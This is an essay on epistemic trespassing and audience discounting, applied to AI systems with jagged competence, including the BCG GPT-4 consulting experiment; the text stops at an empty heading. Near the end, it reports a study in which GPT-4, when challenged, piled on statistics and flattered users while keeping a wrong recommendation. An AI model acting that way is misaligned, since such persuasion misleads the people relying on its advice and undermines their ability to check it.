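# Epistemic trespassing and the uneven competence of AI

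## Epistemic trespassing and how audiences discount it

Epistemic trespassing, a term from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, happens when someone competent in one field passes judgment on a question in another field where they lack the needed evidence or skills. The standard example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and later told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

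Audiences can defend against epistemic trespassing by discounting, which means giving a speaker's word less weight on questions outside the speaker's competence. A sensible listener would trust Pauling a great deal on molecules and very little on colds.

AI systems give the subject new interest because they answer questions in every field and are much better at some than at others. Researchers describe them as having a jagged profile, meaning that their pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks differs markedly from the human one. Whether a machine that may have no beliefs can trespass at all is a separate question. Before asking whether people could discount a machine's claims as they discount a chemist's claims outside chemistry, it helps to know how people discount each other's claims and how well they do it.

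### What makes something a trespass

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines a field as a set of questions that people answer with a shared body of evidence and skills. A field can be much narrower than an academic discipline, and its borders can be blurry. Biochemists and molecular biologists, for example, work on some of the same questions. Expertise is relative to a field at a particular time. Experts have enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to evaluate that evidence well. They don't need diplomas, and they don't have to be right. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, even though many of his views turned out to be wrong.

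On this definition Pauling had plenty of expertise, just not about vitamins and cancer. There is nothing wrong with a chemist looking into medicine, and Ballantyne is happy for people to investigate whatever they like. The trouble starts when they hold confident opinions there. Bystanders believe them, and the real experts have to waste time on refutations. (Pauling's campaign did please somebody: the makers of vitamin C tablets, who helped pay for it.)

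Pauling's trespassing is easy to spot in hindsight, but trespassing is harder to notice with hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining the extinction that killed off the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and hardly anybody is an expert in all four. Questions can also become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers mostly studied free will by analysing concepts and inventing thought experiments. Then neuroscientists and psychologists began contributing data, and philosophers who carried on as before became trespassers even though they were still working on the same question.

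An expert answering a hybridized question may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. For example, someone who has read every brain-scanning paper on free will may lack the skills to judge the statistics, while a statistician may have those skills but not have read the papers.

Ballantyne proposes that experts in one field who accept a claim have a reason to lower their confidence in it when they recognise that they lack another field's evidence about it, or the skills to evaluate that evidence. The exception is when they have reason to accept a defence, meaning a fact that shows they are breaking no norm of good judgment. The reason to lower confidence is indirect. Someone who learns that Pauling was not a medical researcher learns about the quality of the process that produced his opinion on vitamin C, but nothing directly about vitamin C itself.

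Ballantyne uses the example of a mechanic to answer the objection that trespassers can rely on their own field and skip the other. The mechanic knows two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes hours, and can sensibly skip the slow test after running the quick one. But the mechanic has good reason to think the quick test is enough, whereas anyone who knows that a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that one field's tools are enough.

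A trespasser can fix the problem by learning the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did with the science of free will, or by answering only the narrower questions that belong to the home field. Ballantyne leaves open how far confidence should fall under the principle. That is a gap, because an audience needs that number to decide how much to discount the trespasser's claims.

### Three defences, and why they usually fail

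Trespassers can keep their confidence by claiming that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This defence works against astrology but is much harder to make against a functioning science, because it requires good grounds for thinking the field worthless, and anyone who gets them by mastering the field is no longer a trespasser. People are also far too quick to use it. Ballantyne, who works on the theory of knowledge, reports losing count of the philosophers from other specialities who called one of its central puzzles a complete waste of time.

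Another defence of trespassing is that evidence from the trespasser's home field already settles the matter. Anyone who claims this about an interdisciplinary question that is still disputed should explain why the evidence hasn't ended the dispute.

Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by claiming that their skills transfer to the new field. A physicist might think, for example, that philosophy takes only clear thinking and that physics teaches it. But even if the skills transfer, the trespasser still has to get the evidence. Psychologists have spent over a century studying whether skills transfer, with mixed but informative results.

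In a 1941 replication of a 1908 experiment, boys at a school in Cincinnati fired BB guns at a target under water. One group had first heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes a submerged object appear where it isn't. When the experimenters changed the depth of the target, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. The knowledge transferred, but to a very similar task, with the same gun and the same water, not much later. Psychologists call this near transfer. The evidence for far transfer, across different subjects and settings and long stretches of time, is much weaker.

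People can fail to apply a skill outside the setting where they learned it. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. In another experiment, people who had solved a brain-teaser about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was presented as a problem about warfare. Sometimes a skill also transfers when it shouldn't. Researchers asked middle school students how old a ship's captain is, given that the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and about three quarters gave a number. One student who answered 36 said it was easy because you only had to add.

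Ballantyne concludes that trespassers can rarely count on their skills transferring to a new field. First, they have no track record there, and success in their own field is poor evidence of success elsewhere, because small changes of context can prevent skills from transferring. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims to play bebop, the right response is to ask to hear them play it. Second, trespassers lack background knowledge, and without it general advice such as "consider both sides" is useless, because you have to know what the sides are. They can count on transfer when they know in advance that the two fields share the same underlying structure.

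Much of this evidence concerns schoolchildren and puzzles, so applying it to Nobel laureates is a bit of a leap. In the study closest to their case, the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high school seniors conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, historians of other places and periods came next, and the students came last. Competence seems to decline gradually with distance from a specialty, since the historians from other fields kept a good part of their advantage over the students.

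Trespassing matters more because trespassers generally sound sure of themselves. People who know little about a subject also tend to lack the knowledge they would need to notice it, which is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, so Ballantyne predicts that many trespassers will stay confident. They are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match the share of their answers that prove correct. A listener who relies on a speaker's confidence will miss the point where the speaker's expertise ends.

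### Are the fences real?

A common reply to Ballantyne is that fields are much less separate than he suggests. For example, a haematologist in charge of a patient may overrule an oncologist's recommendation of a bone marrow transplant because the haematologist knows the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to qualify for one. This crosses a boundary between fields but is good medicine. Fields overlap, and some sit entirely inside others. Where two fields overlap, competence in one is also competence in the other, so on this view suspicion should grow only as the overlap shrinks. Andrew Wakefield, whose fraudulent 1998 paper linked the MMR vaccine to autism, was a gastroenterologist who spoke as if he had an immunologist's authority, well outside the overlap between the two fields.

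This is a fair correction, although Ballantyne can accommodate much of it, since a field in the original sense can be as narrow as you like. It makes the audience's task harder, because listeners can't tell from a job title how much gastroenterology overlaps with immunology.

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises a related worry about who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, narrows the charge of trespassing to people who adjudicate, meaning that they reach a verdict on another field's question from their own assessment of the evidence instead of taking the word of the people who work there. By this definition, scientists who collaborate across fields or query a neighbouring field's result are not trespassing.

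In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. But they think this isn't enough to justify the trespass, because a trespasser also has to know how, and to whom, to defer. That means taking the field's opinions and the shape of its debate very seriously, and being suitably cautious about dissent. This is mostly know-how that people pick up through long experience in a field, so outsiders almost never have it. If Levy and Varley are right, a brilliant newcomer who has read everything can still go badly wrong by not knowing which strange-looking consensus is solid and which one the insiders privately doubt.

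Ballantyne's own remedy is for a trespasser to check an answer with a colleague from the other field. This works as an "easement", the legal term for a right to cross somebody else's land.

### How an audience discounts

Listeners can't directly see a speaker's evidence and skills, so they usually rely on credentials, track record and the judgment of other experts. Pauling's credentials and the judgment of other experts were easy to interpret, because his scientific Nobel Prize was for chemistry and medical researchers disagreed with him. A worried parent reading about Wakefield's paper in 1999 could have used the same method. A medical researcher would have said that one study settles little, and an immunologist would have pointed out that Wakefield was from another speciality.

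In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five commonsense criteria that novices can use to judge between conflicting experts: who argues better, how many other experts agree, what people qualified to judge the experts think of them (which includes credentials), what interests and biases the experts have, and who has been right before. Levy agrees that people use these criteria and that the criteria pick out reliable experts, but objects that novices can't apply them well in the cases where they would be most useful.

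Consider credentials. In long-running disputes both sides have excellent ones. The campaign to cast doubt on climate science could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Agreement among experts counts for more when they reached their views independently, but working out how much scientists in some field ought to rely on each other takes inside knowledge of that field. Track records have a similar problem. If your new brake pads work, that shows your mechanic can fit brake pads, and it tells you nothing about whether you needed new ones. Some successes are easier to see, and Levy's example is ChatGPT, where anybody can tell normal operation from a breakdown that produces obvious nonsense. (A fluent wrong answer is a different matter.)

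Levy therefore calls the choice between rival experts a novice form of trespassing. A layperson may not even be able to tell whether someone is trespassing. William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate, looks like a trespasser to anyone who doesn't know that many physicists work in climate science. On this account, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. If you trust universities, you trust the people they give degrees to, so checking credentials will mislead you further if you start out trusting the wrong institutions.

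Simpson and Handfield (2025) read Levy's book *Bad Beliefs* as claiming that it is rational to defer unquestioningly to authorities with expert status. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, answers that they have badly mischaracterised his position. The case against Goldman's list doesn't depend on who is right about Levy's wider views on deference. However, it is strongest for long disputes between people who all look qualified. Discounting Pauling on vitamin C is easier, because a listener only has to notice that the question is medical and the speaker is a chemist.

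### How well people do it

People seem to be rather good at the simpler task of judging which experts are pertinent to a topic. WAMC's *We may not need an electorate of scientists* (2016) describes a study of 98 undergraduates by Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm at the University of Münster. The students read texts adapted from articles in *Science* and *Nature* and judged how pertinent experts from various disciplines were to each topic. Their judgments matched bibliometric data on the original articles well, regardless of how much general science they knew.

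People also use this knowledge when deciding whom to trust. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, showed 498 Americans short biographies of invented experts on topics ranging from skincare to police brutality, and varied each detail at random. Participants ranked signs of expertise roughly as a philosopher would recommend. Long research experience raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53, and recognition from other scientists by 0.41. Weaker signs had smaller effects, with an Ivy League degree adding 0.11 and a big social media following 0.09.

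In a further experiment, 1,776 participants, recruited in roughly equal numbers from each side of the abortion debate, read about the author of a best-selling book on abortion. The author was either a medical graduate with a long research career or a mechanical engineer who had taken up the topic three years before the book. Some participants also learned the author's position. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average trust score of 5.05 to the engineer who agreed with them and 4.01 to the medical researcher who disagreed. Qualifications also affected trust, but the author's opinion explained more than twice as much of the variation. Participants also rated the author's academic background as more relevant when they liked the conclusion.

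Abortion is one of the most heated topics the researchers could have picked, and they note that expertise may prevail on calmer ones. They also note, in the other direction, that people can easily tell an engineer talking about medicine is trespassing, but a chemist like Pauling might seem close enough to the field.

Both of those studies told people the sources' credentials. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) had people infer competence from a track record instead. Participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", a category the experimenters had made up and assigned at random, and between shapes gave their views on political statements. They also saw the answers of four sources, presented as other participants but actually algorithms. Two sources were right about the shapes 80% of the time and two were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.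 Within each pair, one source agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and the other on 20%. Participants then classified new shapes, with a bonus for good performance, and on each trial chose which of two sources to consult. With no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

| Source | Chosen (first experiment) | Rated competence, 0–100 | Chosen (replication) | Rated competence, 0–100 |
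|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 33% | 75 | 33% | 72 |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 30% | 69 | 27% | 67 |
| Opposed, 80% accurate | 24% | 63 | 23% | 62 |
| Opposed, 50% accurate | 13% | 56 | 18% | 58 |

Participants favored accurate sources, but they favored politically like-minded ones more, even though the task had nothing to do with politics. In the first experiment, they consulted a like-minded source with coin-flip accuracy more often than an accurate source with opposing political views. In the replication, that difference was small enough to be due to chance, although participants again rated the like-minded source as more competent.

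One limitation is that participants saw only 20 shape answers from each source. Skilled sources got 16 right and the others got 10, which is a small difference to keep track of while also thinking about politics. Poor memory should push the ratings closer together, but it wouldn't tilt them towards political allies. A bigger limitation is that only people who had correctly worked out which sources shared their politics went on to the choice stage (97 out of 154 in the first experiment), so the bias may be weaker among people who pay less attention to a source's politics.

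### What discounting depends on

When people successfully discount what an expert says outside their field, they can do so because of four facts about human experts. If any one of these were not true of a speaker, that speaker would be much harder to discount.

Discounting what people say outside their field makes sense only if they are less reliable there. This is a safe assumption for humans, since expertise takes years to acquire and declines as topics get further from a person's specialty.

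The boundary also has to follow a label that people recognise. A stranger who hears that a speaker is a chemist knows roughly which thousands of questions the speaker can answer, and the Münster students could use labels like this without knowing the science. If an expert were excellent on half the questions in chemistry and hopeless on the other half, with no theme to distinguish the halves, nobody could make use of the boundary between them.

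When the biography listed a degree, people used it well to judge expertise, at least until politics interfered. The blap players saw only a string of right and wrong answers, with no label, and they relied partly on political agreement to judge who was good at the task. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but they fit the idea that a visible label lets people make judgments about expertise that most can't make from a raw track record.

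Finally, the boundary has to stay fixed long enough for people to learn it. A chemist's expertise is still in chemistry six months later, but if it moved every few months, listeners would keep discounting the wrong things. Human boundaries do shift, as free will researchers found out, but that took decades. Faster changes confuse even professionals. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts from outside epidemiology, who should normally defer on scientific questions such as vaccination, had quite different responsibilities once the coronavirus arrived.

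## Whether an AI system can trespass

Pauling had a field of expertise, believed what he said about vitamin C, and deserved some blame for saying it. None of this is obviously true of a large language model, an AI system that is trained on huge amounts of text and produces answers by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

### Looking for a home field

Trespassing requires competence in some other field. In *Epistemic neighbors*, Watson (2022) uses this condition to exclude the "kibitzer", a chess term for someone who has an opinion on every move but no training. Kibitzers can be wrong often without trespassing, because they have no expertise to trade on. A chatbot that was mediocre at everything would also be a kibitzer, but current systems perform at an expert level on some tasks, so they do have expertise to trade on.

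It's less clear what a language model's home field would be, because its training text covers nearly every field. That breadth doesn't show that a model never trespasses, since Ballantyne requires experts to have both evidence and skills. The text can include most of the published research on free will, far more than a visiting philosopher would read, but it is much better at supplying this evidence than the skill to weigh it. A jagged profile also means that skills vary a lot from task to task. The typical machine trespass would therefore involve evidence without skill, unlike that of a physicist who thinks that clear thinking is enough for philosophy and lacks the evidence.

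Even the evidence is incomplete, because training text leaves out unpublished results, events after its cut-off date and most unwritten know-how, including a sense of whom to defer to, which Levy and Varley think outsiders almost never have. A model can also fail to use a finding that was in its training text.

Since a field can be as narrow as you like, an obvious fix is to define an AI system's field as the domains in which it is reliable, provided those domains are defined before anyone looks at its answers. If the field were simply whatever the system got right, every mistake would be a trespass by definition, and the term would be useless. "Proofs in graph theory" and "advice on rent control" are usable domains because you can tell which one a question belongs to before anyone has answered it.

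### Do a machine's skills transfer?

Ballantyne doubts human trespassers' claims that their skills transfer, because they usually lack the new field's evidence, its background knowledge and a track record there. A language model seems better placed on all three. Its training text covers much of the evidence and background, and a tester can establish a track record by asking it a thousand questions from the new field.

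Where nobody has run such a test, the defence is probably weaker for a machine than for a person. People give human experts some leeway in neighbouring fields, and Watson explains why they are often right to. A lung specialist knows a good deal about drugs because medical training covers them. An estate agent can spot a mistake in mortgage documents after years of watching mortgages go through.

But Watson's argument assumes that people acquire expertise through long experience or rigorous training in a specialty, and Watson accepts that it fails if they don't. Language models learn from text on every subject at once. A model that is good on lung disease may well be decent on drug doses too, but somebody has to check, because no medical school has trained it in both.

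Checking also helps explain why some boundary crossing is harmless. Watson describes how InnoCentive, a company started by the drug maker Eli Lilly, posted online 21 problems that Lilly's chemists couldn't solve. Outsiders, including a lawyer who specialised in chemical patents, solved just over a third of them. It would be silly to call this trespassing, since a chemist can test a proposed solution whether it comes from another chemist, a lawyer or a machine.

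### Belief and blame

Ballantyne's principle gives experts a reason to lower their confidence when they recognise that they lack another field's resources. If a language model has no beliefs, it has no confidence of this kind to lower, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, finds Ballantyne's analysis too limited even for humans. DiPaolo thinks a good account should explain what is wrong with failing to acknowledge one's trespassing, and that the explanation should depend on the trespasser's being an expert. On DiPaolo's account, trespassers abuse their expert authority and neglect the vulnerabilities of novices. Watson agrees, and gives the example of an uncle or cousin, an engineer, who lectures the family about politics. This relative has no authority on politics, but nobody worries much, because the relative isn't using engineering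 to win the argument and the family wouldn't be persuaded by it anyway.

DiPaolo's account places the problem in the relationship between speaker and listener rather than in the speaker's mind, which makes it easier to apply to machines. It still doesn't fully apply, because abuse and neglect are things we blame someone for, and a system with no attitudes can't neglect anyone. The charge would fit a company quite well if it advertised its model's mathematical results in order to sell the model as a general adviser.

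### Is the output testimony?

A similar problem comes up with testimony, the philosophers' term for telling people things. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which is a mental state. Bell presumes that current AI systems lack mental states but notes that some philosophers disagree. On this view, a language model never testifies, so it can't testify outside its field either.

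Some philosophers respond by changing the concepts. Ori Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony, and Rico Hauswald has redefined epistemic authority so that machines can have it. Bell doubts that this helps much with the questions people want answered, and suggests modelling the system as a human testifier instead. This means reasoning about the system as if it were a person, for a particular purpose, while keeping track of how it differs from one.

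This works rather well for trespassing. Like Pauling, a language model has uneven competence and listeners who can't easily check its answers. Unlike him, it probably has no intentions, which would rule out blame. It also lacks a credential like his doctorate in chemistry, which gave listeners the easiest way to know when to discount what he said.

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that language models can be credible experts in limited circumstances but can't be credible ordinary testifiers. This sounds odd because experts seem to be ordinary testifiers with extra qualifications, but it looks less strange in light of a theory DuVall reviews from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. On this theory, speakers are trustworthy on a given occasion if they are sincere and are competent about the particular claim. A model might be competent in algebra but not in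 housing policy, and it's hard to say what sincerity would mean for it. Either way, the user needs some reason to trust the output other than that the model produced it.

Another worry is that whatever a language model passes on from its training text is second-hand. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer purely on a medical student's word. The diagnosis is correct, but she thinks the oncologist shouldn't assert it, because an expert should be able to explain it. Bird and Hills (2024) disagree in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, since science and medicine couldn't operate if experts never passed on each other's results. In one of their examples, a laboratory sends a haematologist only the result of a blood test when the analysis is straightforward, and the underlying data when it isn't. In the straightforward case, the haematologist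 can properly tell a patient "you are anaemic" without seeing the data.

If Bird and Hills are right, an AI system doesn't trespass by relaying other people's findings. But the arrangement with the laboratory works only if the staff recognise the hard cases and hand them over. A laboratory that sent back equally clear-cut results for every sample, including those it couldn't interpret, would be dangerous.

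### The case against treating models as agents at all

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, would reject most of this discussion. They argue that language models don't form beliefs and so can neither deserve trust nor fail to deserve it. In their description, a model takes the text so far, c = (w₁, …, wₜ), where each w is a word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability P(w | c) to every possible next piece, picks one using those probabilities, and repeats. This procedure ranks continuations by how likely they are, not by whether they are true.

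They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users feel that they know something without having judged it. They say explicitly that the problem goes beyond misplaced authority. It would remain even if every answer were correct.

They have a point about the users. Someone who accepts a string of correct answers without seeing the grounds for them hasn't learned to judge the next one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite research showing that people treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility, including a mock trial in which jurors rated more confident witnesses as more expert. Language models can sound fluent and confident when they are wrong, so these cues are poor guides to where a model is reliable.

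The argument from word probabilities is weaker. It describes only the last step and doesn't explain how the network computes the probabilities, which is where any reasoning would have to happen. The paper also argues that models can't withhold judgment because they must always produce an output. But "I don't know" is an output too, and a tester can measure whether a model gives it on the right questions.

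A thing can be reliable or unreliable without being an agent. A kitchen scale has no beliefs, but it can be accurate up to five kilograms and useless above that. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that a model's output can match the facts when external mechanisms constrain it. So even on their view, the same model could be much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

### Trust that crosses the boundary

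One version of trespassing can still apply to AI without requiring the machine to believe or intend anything. It happens when people extend their trust in a system from one domain to another where it is less reliable, and nothing in the output shows the difference. Watson describes human trespassing similarly. A novice has good reason to trust an expert in the expert's true domain, and trespassing distorts that trust without the novice noticing.

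Suppose a city official who likes mathematics spends a month using a language model to prove theorems. The model writes each proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. The official sees only the proofs that pass, all of which are correct. Then the official asks the same model whether the city should cap rents, and it answers as fluently and in as confident a tone as it did in the proofs.

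This question is hybridized because answering it takes economics, housing law and knowledge of the city, plus a decision about who should bear the costs. Levy gives the example of a virologist, who can judge how a virus evolves but usually can't judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. The official might well remember this limit when consulting a virologist but forget it when consulting the model, because the model has no job title indicating a specialty.

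The official has also given the model credit that partly belongs to the checker. The two programs produced the perfect record together, and the model alone might have produced many faulty proofs. There is no checker for rent control. If the model is just as reliable on housing policy, the official has been careless but is unharmed, but if it is less reliable, the month of perfect proofs has made the official easier to mislead.

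A general warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't help much, because it would apply equally to the proofs and the policy advice. Even a more specific warning may not be enough where the stakes are high. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses in court can't avoid trespassing merely by saying that they aren't speaking as experts on some point.

### Is this just another word for error?

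A sceptic could say that the idea of trespassing adds nothing to the ordinary idea of a mistake. If the advice on rents is bad, the model got it wrong, and the remedy is a model that gets fewer things wrong. Disputes over who owns a question make the idea look even less useful. Noahpinion asks what gives philosophers of religion the right to keep Dawkins out, and adds that, according to several commenters, many religious studies scholars regard the philosophers as the trespassers. On the sceptic's view, it would be simpler to ignore who owns the question and ask whether the answer is right.

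The version based on misplaced trust doesn't require the question to belong to anyone, since the boundary depends on how often the system is right. It also takes into account where errors occur, which a total count doesn't show. Two systems could each answer 900 mathematics questions and 100 policy questions and make 58 mistakes, for an overall accuracy of 94.2%. The first might make 52 of its mistakes in mathematics and 6 in policy, so it would be about equally reliable in both. The second might make 18 in mathematics and 40 in policy, so it would be right 98% of the time in mathematics and 60% of the time in policy.

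The two systems have the same total error. But a user who assumes that every answer is as reliable as the system's average will be about right with the first system, and will overestimate the second's accuracy on policy by 34 percentage points. Having a human expert check all 100 policy answers would also help more with the second system, catching 40 mistakes rather than 6.

These invented figures depend on somebody being able to mark policy answers right or wrong. That's feasible for what happened to rents after the last cap, but much harder for whether the city should impose another one, because part of that disagreement is about values. So reliability can be hardest to measure on the questions where the official most needs to know it. The sceptic would also be right about any system whose mistakes followed no pattern users could recognise in advance, since users could only trust it a bit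 less on everything.

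## The consulting experiment that named the jagged frontier

The best-known experiment on working with an unevenly competent AI took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave some BCG consultants access to GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, and compared their work with that of consultants who had no AI. GPT-4 made the consultants much better at one assignment and worse at another. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title in *Organization Science*, with some different headline numbers.

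The "jagged frontier" is the line between tasks where AI helps people and tasks where it makes them do worse. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study, compares it in the blog One Useful Thing to an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. Tasks that seem equally hard are the same distance from the centre, but they can fall on opposite sides of the wall. GPT-4 could write a sonnet, for example, but kept failing to write a poem of exactly 50 words.

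This frontier depends on the users as well as the machine, so it isn't quite the same as a competence boundary. A model could get a task wrong every time and do little harm if everybody noticed the errors.

### Shoes and brands

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. They had good reason to try hard, since participation counted towards their annual bonus and BCG told managers who the top performers were. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, to measure their starting ability. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it.

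Each consultant got one of the two assignments. In the first, 385 people invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch, answering up to 18 questions in 90 minutes. Their tasks included coming up with ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Business school students graded the answers from 1 to 10.

The other 373 people wrote a memo to the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. The memo had to recommend one brand for investment, and there was a right answer. They had up to an hour to write it, using a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders.

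| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoes: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoes: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brands: how well argued (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brands: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

### The task GPT-4 did well

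On the shoe assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more questions and worked 25.1% faster. The 2023 working paper also reported that their answers were about 40% better, a figure people still quote. In the 2026 version, Dell'Acqua and colleagues put the improvement at 29.9% for consultants with GPT-4 alone and 33.9% for those who also had the overview, or about 32% on average. The later version averages three graders' marks for each answer instead of two, which may explain the change.

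The size of the improvement depends a lot on who grades the work. Shoe design experts who graded all 18 questions found gains of 36% to 39%, while designers who judged only the creativity of each shoe idea found gains of 12% to 14%. But all the graders preferred the work done with AI, so the direction of the effect seems reliable.

Weaker performers gained more from AI. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, puts the gains at 31% for people in the bottom half on the first task and 11% for those in the top half, updating the working paper's figures of 43% and 17%. Some of that gap may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next, with or without AI. Findings on who benefits also vary across studies. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite research on small businesses in Kenya in which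 AI advice helped the stronger entrepreneurs and left the weaker ones worse off.

Many consultants mostly copied and pasted GPT-4's answers, which worked well on this task. BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), reports that for every 10% that people departed from GPT-4's draft, they dropped about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. The main drawback was that the ideas of people using GPT-4 were 41% less diverse as a group.

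### The task chosen to defeat it

On the brand assignment, 84.5% of consultants without AI picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the overview that trained them to use it.

The study's famous 19-point drop in correct answers comes from pooling the two AI groups. Together, 159 of their 244 members got the answer right, or about 65%, compared with 84.5% of the group without AI. The abstract of the 2026 version describes AI users as "19% less likely" to be correct, but that wording is loose because the relative drop is about 23%, the figure that Candelon and colleagues use. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to 35%.

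The evidence that AI access hurt performance is much stronger than the evidence that the overview did. Each AI group did clearly worse than the group without AI. The two AI groups differed by about 11 points, and a gap that large would occur by chance a little under one time in ten if the overview made no difference.

Candelon and colleagues report that even the consultants who had done best on the first task did 17% worse on the brand case when they used GPT-4.

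### Why the wrong answer was convincing

To create this task, the researchers took the kind of business case that BCG uses in job interviews and deliberately revised it over several rounds until pasting the instructions and data into GPT-4 produced a wrong recommendation. The spreadsheet looked complete on its own, but the case's interviews contained details that changed what the numbers meant. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, GPT-4 handled the surface figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews. People could still solve the case by reading the interviews carefully or by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through better.

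That combination makes the error hard to spot. Anyone who checked GPT-4's arithmetic against the spreadsheet would have found nothing wrong. Many participants told the researchers they found its reasoning very convincing.

Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each memo for how clearly and persuasively it argued, and GPT-4 raised these scores whether or not the recommendation was correct. Correct memos written without AI averaged about 6 out of 10, while the study's estimates put wrong memos written with AI at roughly 7. The second figure is imprecise because only 20 people without AI got the answer wrong. A chief executive who judged the memos by their arguments would often have preferred the wrong advice.

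The training for this assignment included a warning that doesn't seem to have helped. According to Candelon and colleagues, it showed people an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for problems of this kind. They suspect that the training made people overconfident about their ability to use the tool. People may also have become better at getting polished answers out of GPT-4, which is harmful when the answers are wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the trained group spent the least time on the case, 26 minutes out of a possible 60.

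Questioning the model didn't reliably fix the problem. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a later study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers on a case like this one. When they asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, it produced more statistics to support it. When they pushed further, it apologized and flattered them but kept the same conclusion. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, which in this case would have meant going back to the interviews.

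The education writer Stephen Downes isn't sure that the case has a correct answer at all, and points out that business students might also defend their approach against a professor. It's a reasonable doubt about a made-up company. But guessing among three brands would be right a third of the time, and 84.5% of the consultants working without AI chose the same one. That suggests the materials really do point to one brand, unless BCG consultants share a house style that outsiders would reject. (BCG consultants also did the marking.)

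### Why "trust it on consulting" would have failed

Both assignments were ordinary consulting work, and the researchers designed them to be about equally complex. A senior BCG executive said they closely matched part of what the consultants do every day. If BCG had told its staff to trust GPT-4 on consulting, they would have produced better shoe launches but more than doubled their wrong answers about brands. Banning GPT-4 from consulting would have prevented those extra mistakes, but BCG would have given up an improvement of about a third on the shoe launches.

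A human consultant's job title is a decent guide to how well they will do both tasks. BCG uses some forms of these tasks to screen applicants, which makes sense only if doing well on them predicts doing well at the job. A client who saw a consultant plan an excellent product launch could reasonably expect the same person to analyze a brand competently, but GPT-4's success at the first task was poor evidence that it would succeed at the second.

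A slightly narrower rule, such as "trust it on writing and creativity but not on analysis", doesn't work well either, because the shoe assignment included analytical questions and GPT-4 improved those answers too. A rule like "don't let it decide a question where interviews change the meaning of a spreadsheet" would have worked. The researchers could have written that rule in advance because they had tested the case on GPT-4, but the consultants had no such test results.

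GPT-4's competence also varied within a single memo. It was bad at choosing the brand but good at arguing for whichever brand the memo recommended. The ideal consultant would have chosen the brand alone and then used GPT-4 to write up the choice, relying on it selectively within a task that takes less than an hour. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues call people who divide up the work like this "centaurs", and people who mix their own work with the AI's at every step "cyborgs". They found both styles among the consultants who got the brand case right. In a later analysis of 244 consultants using GPT-4, researchers classed 60% as cyborgs, according to their summary in Fortune (2026). Working that closely with the model probably makes it harder to notice which steps need a human.

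### How far the result goes

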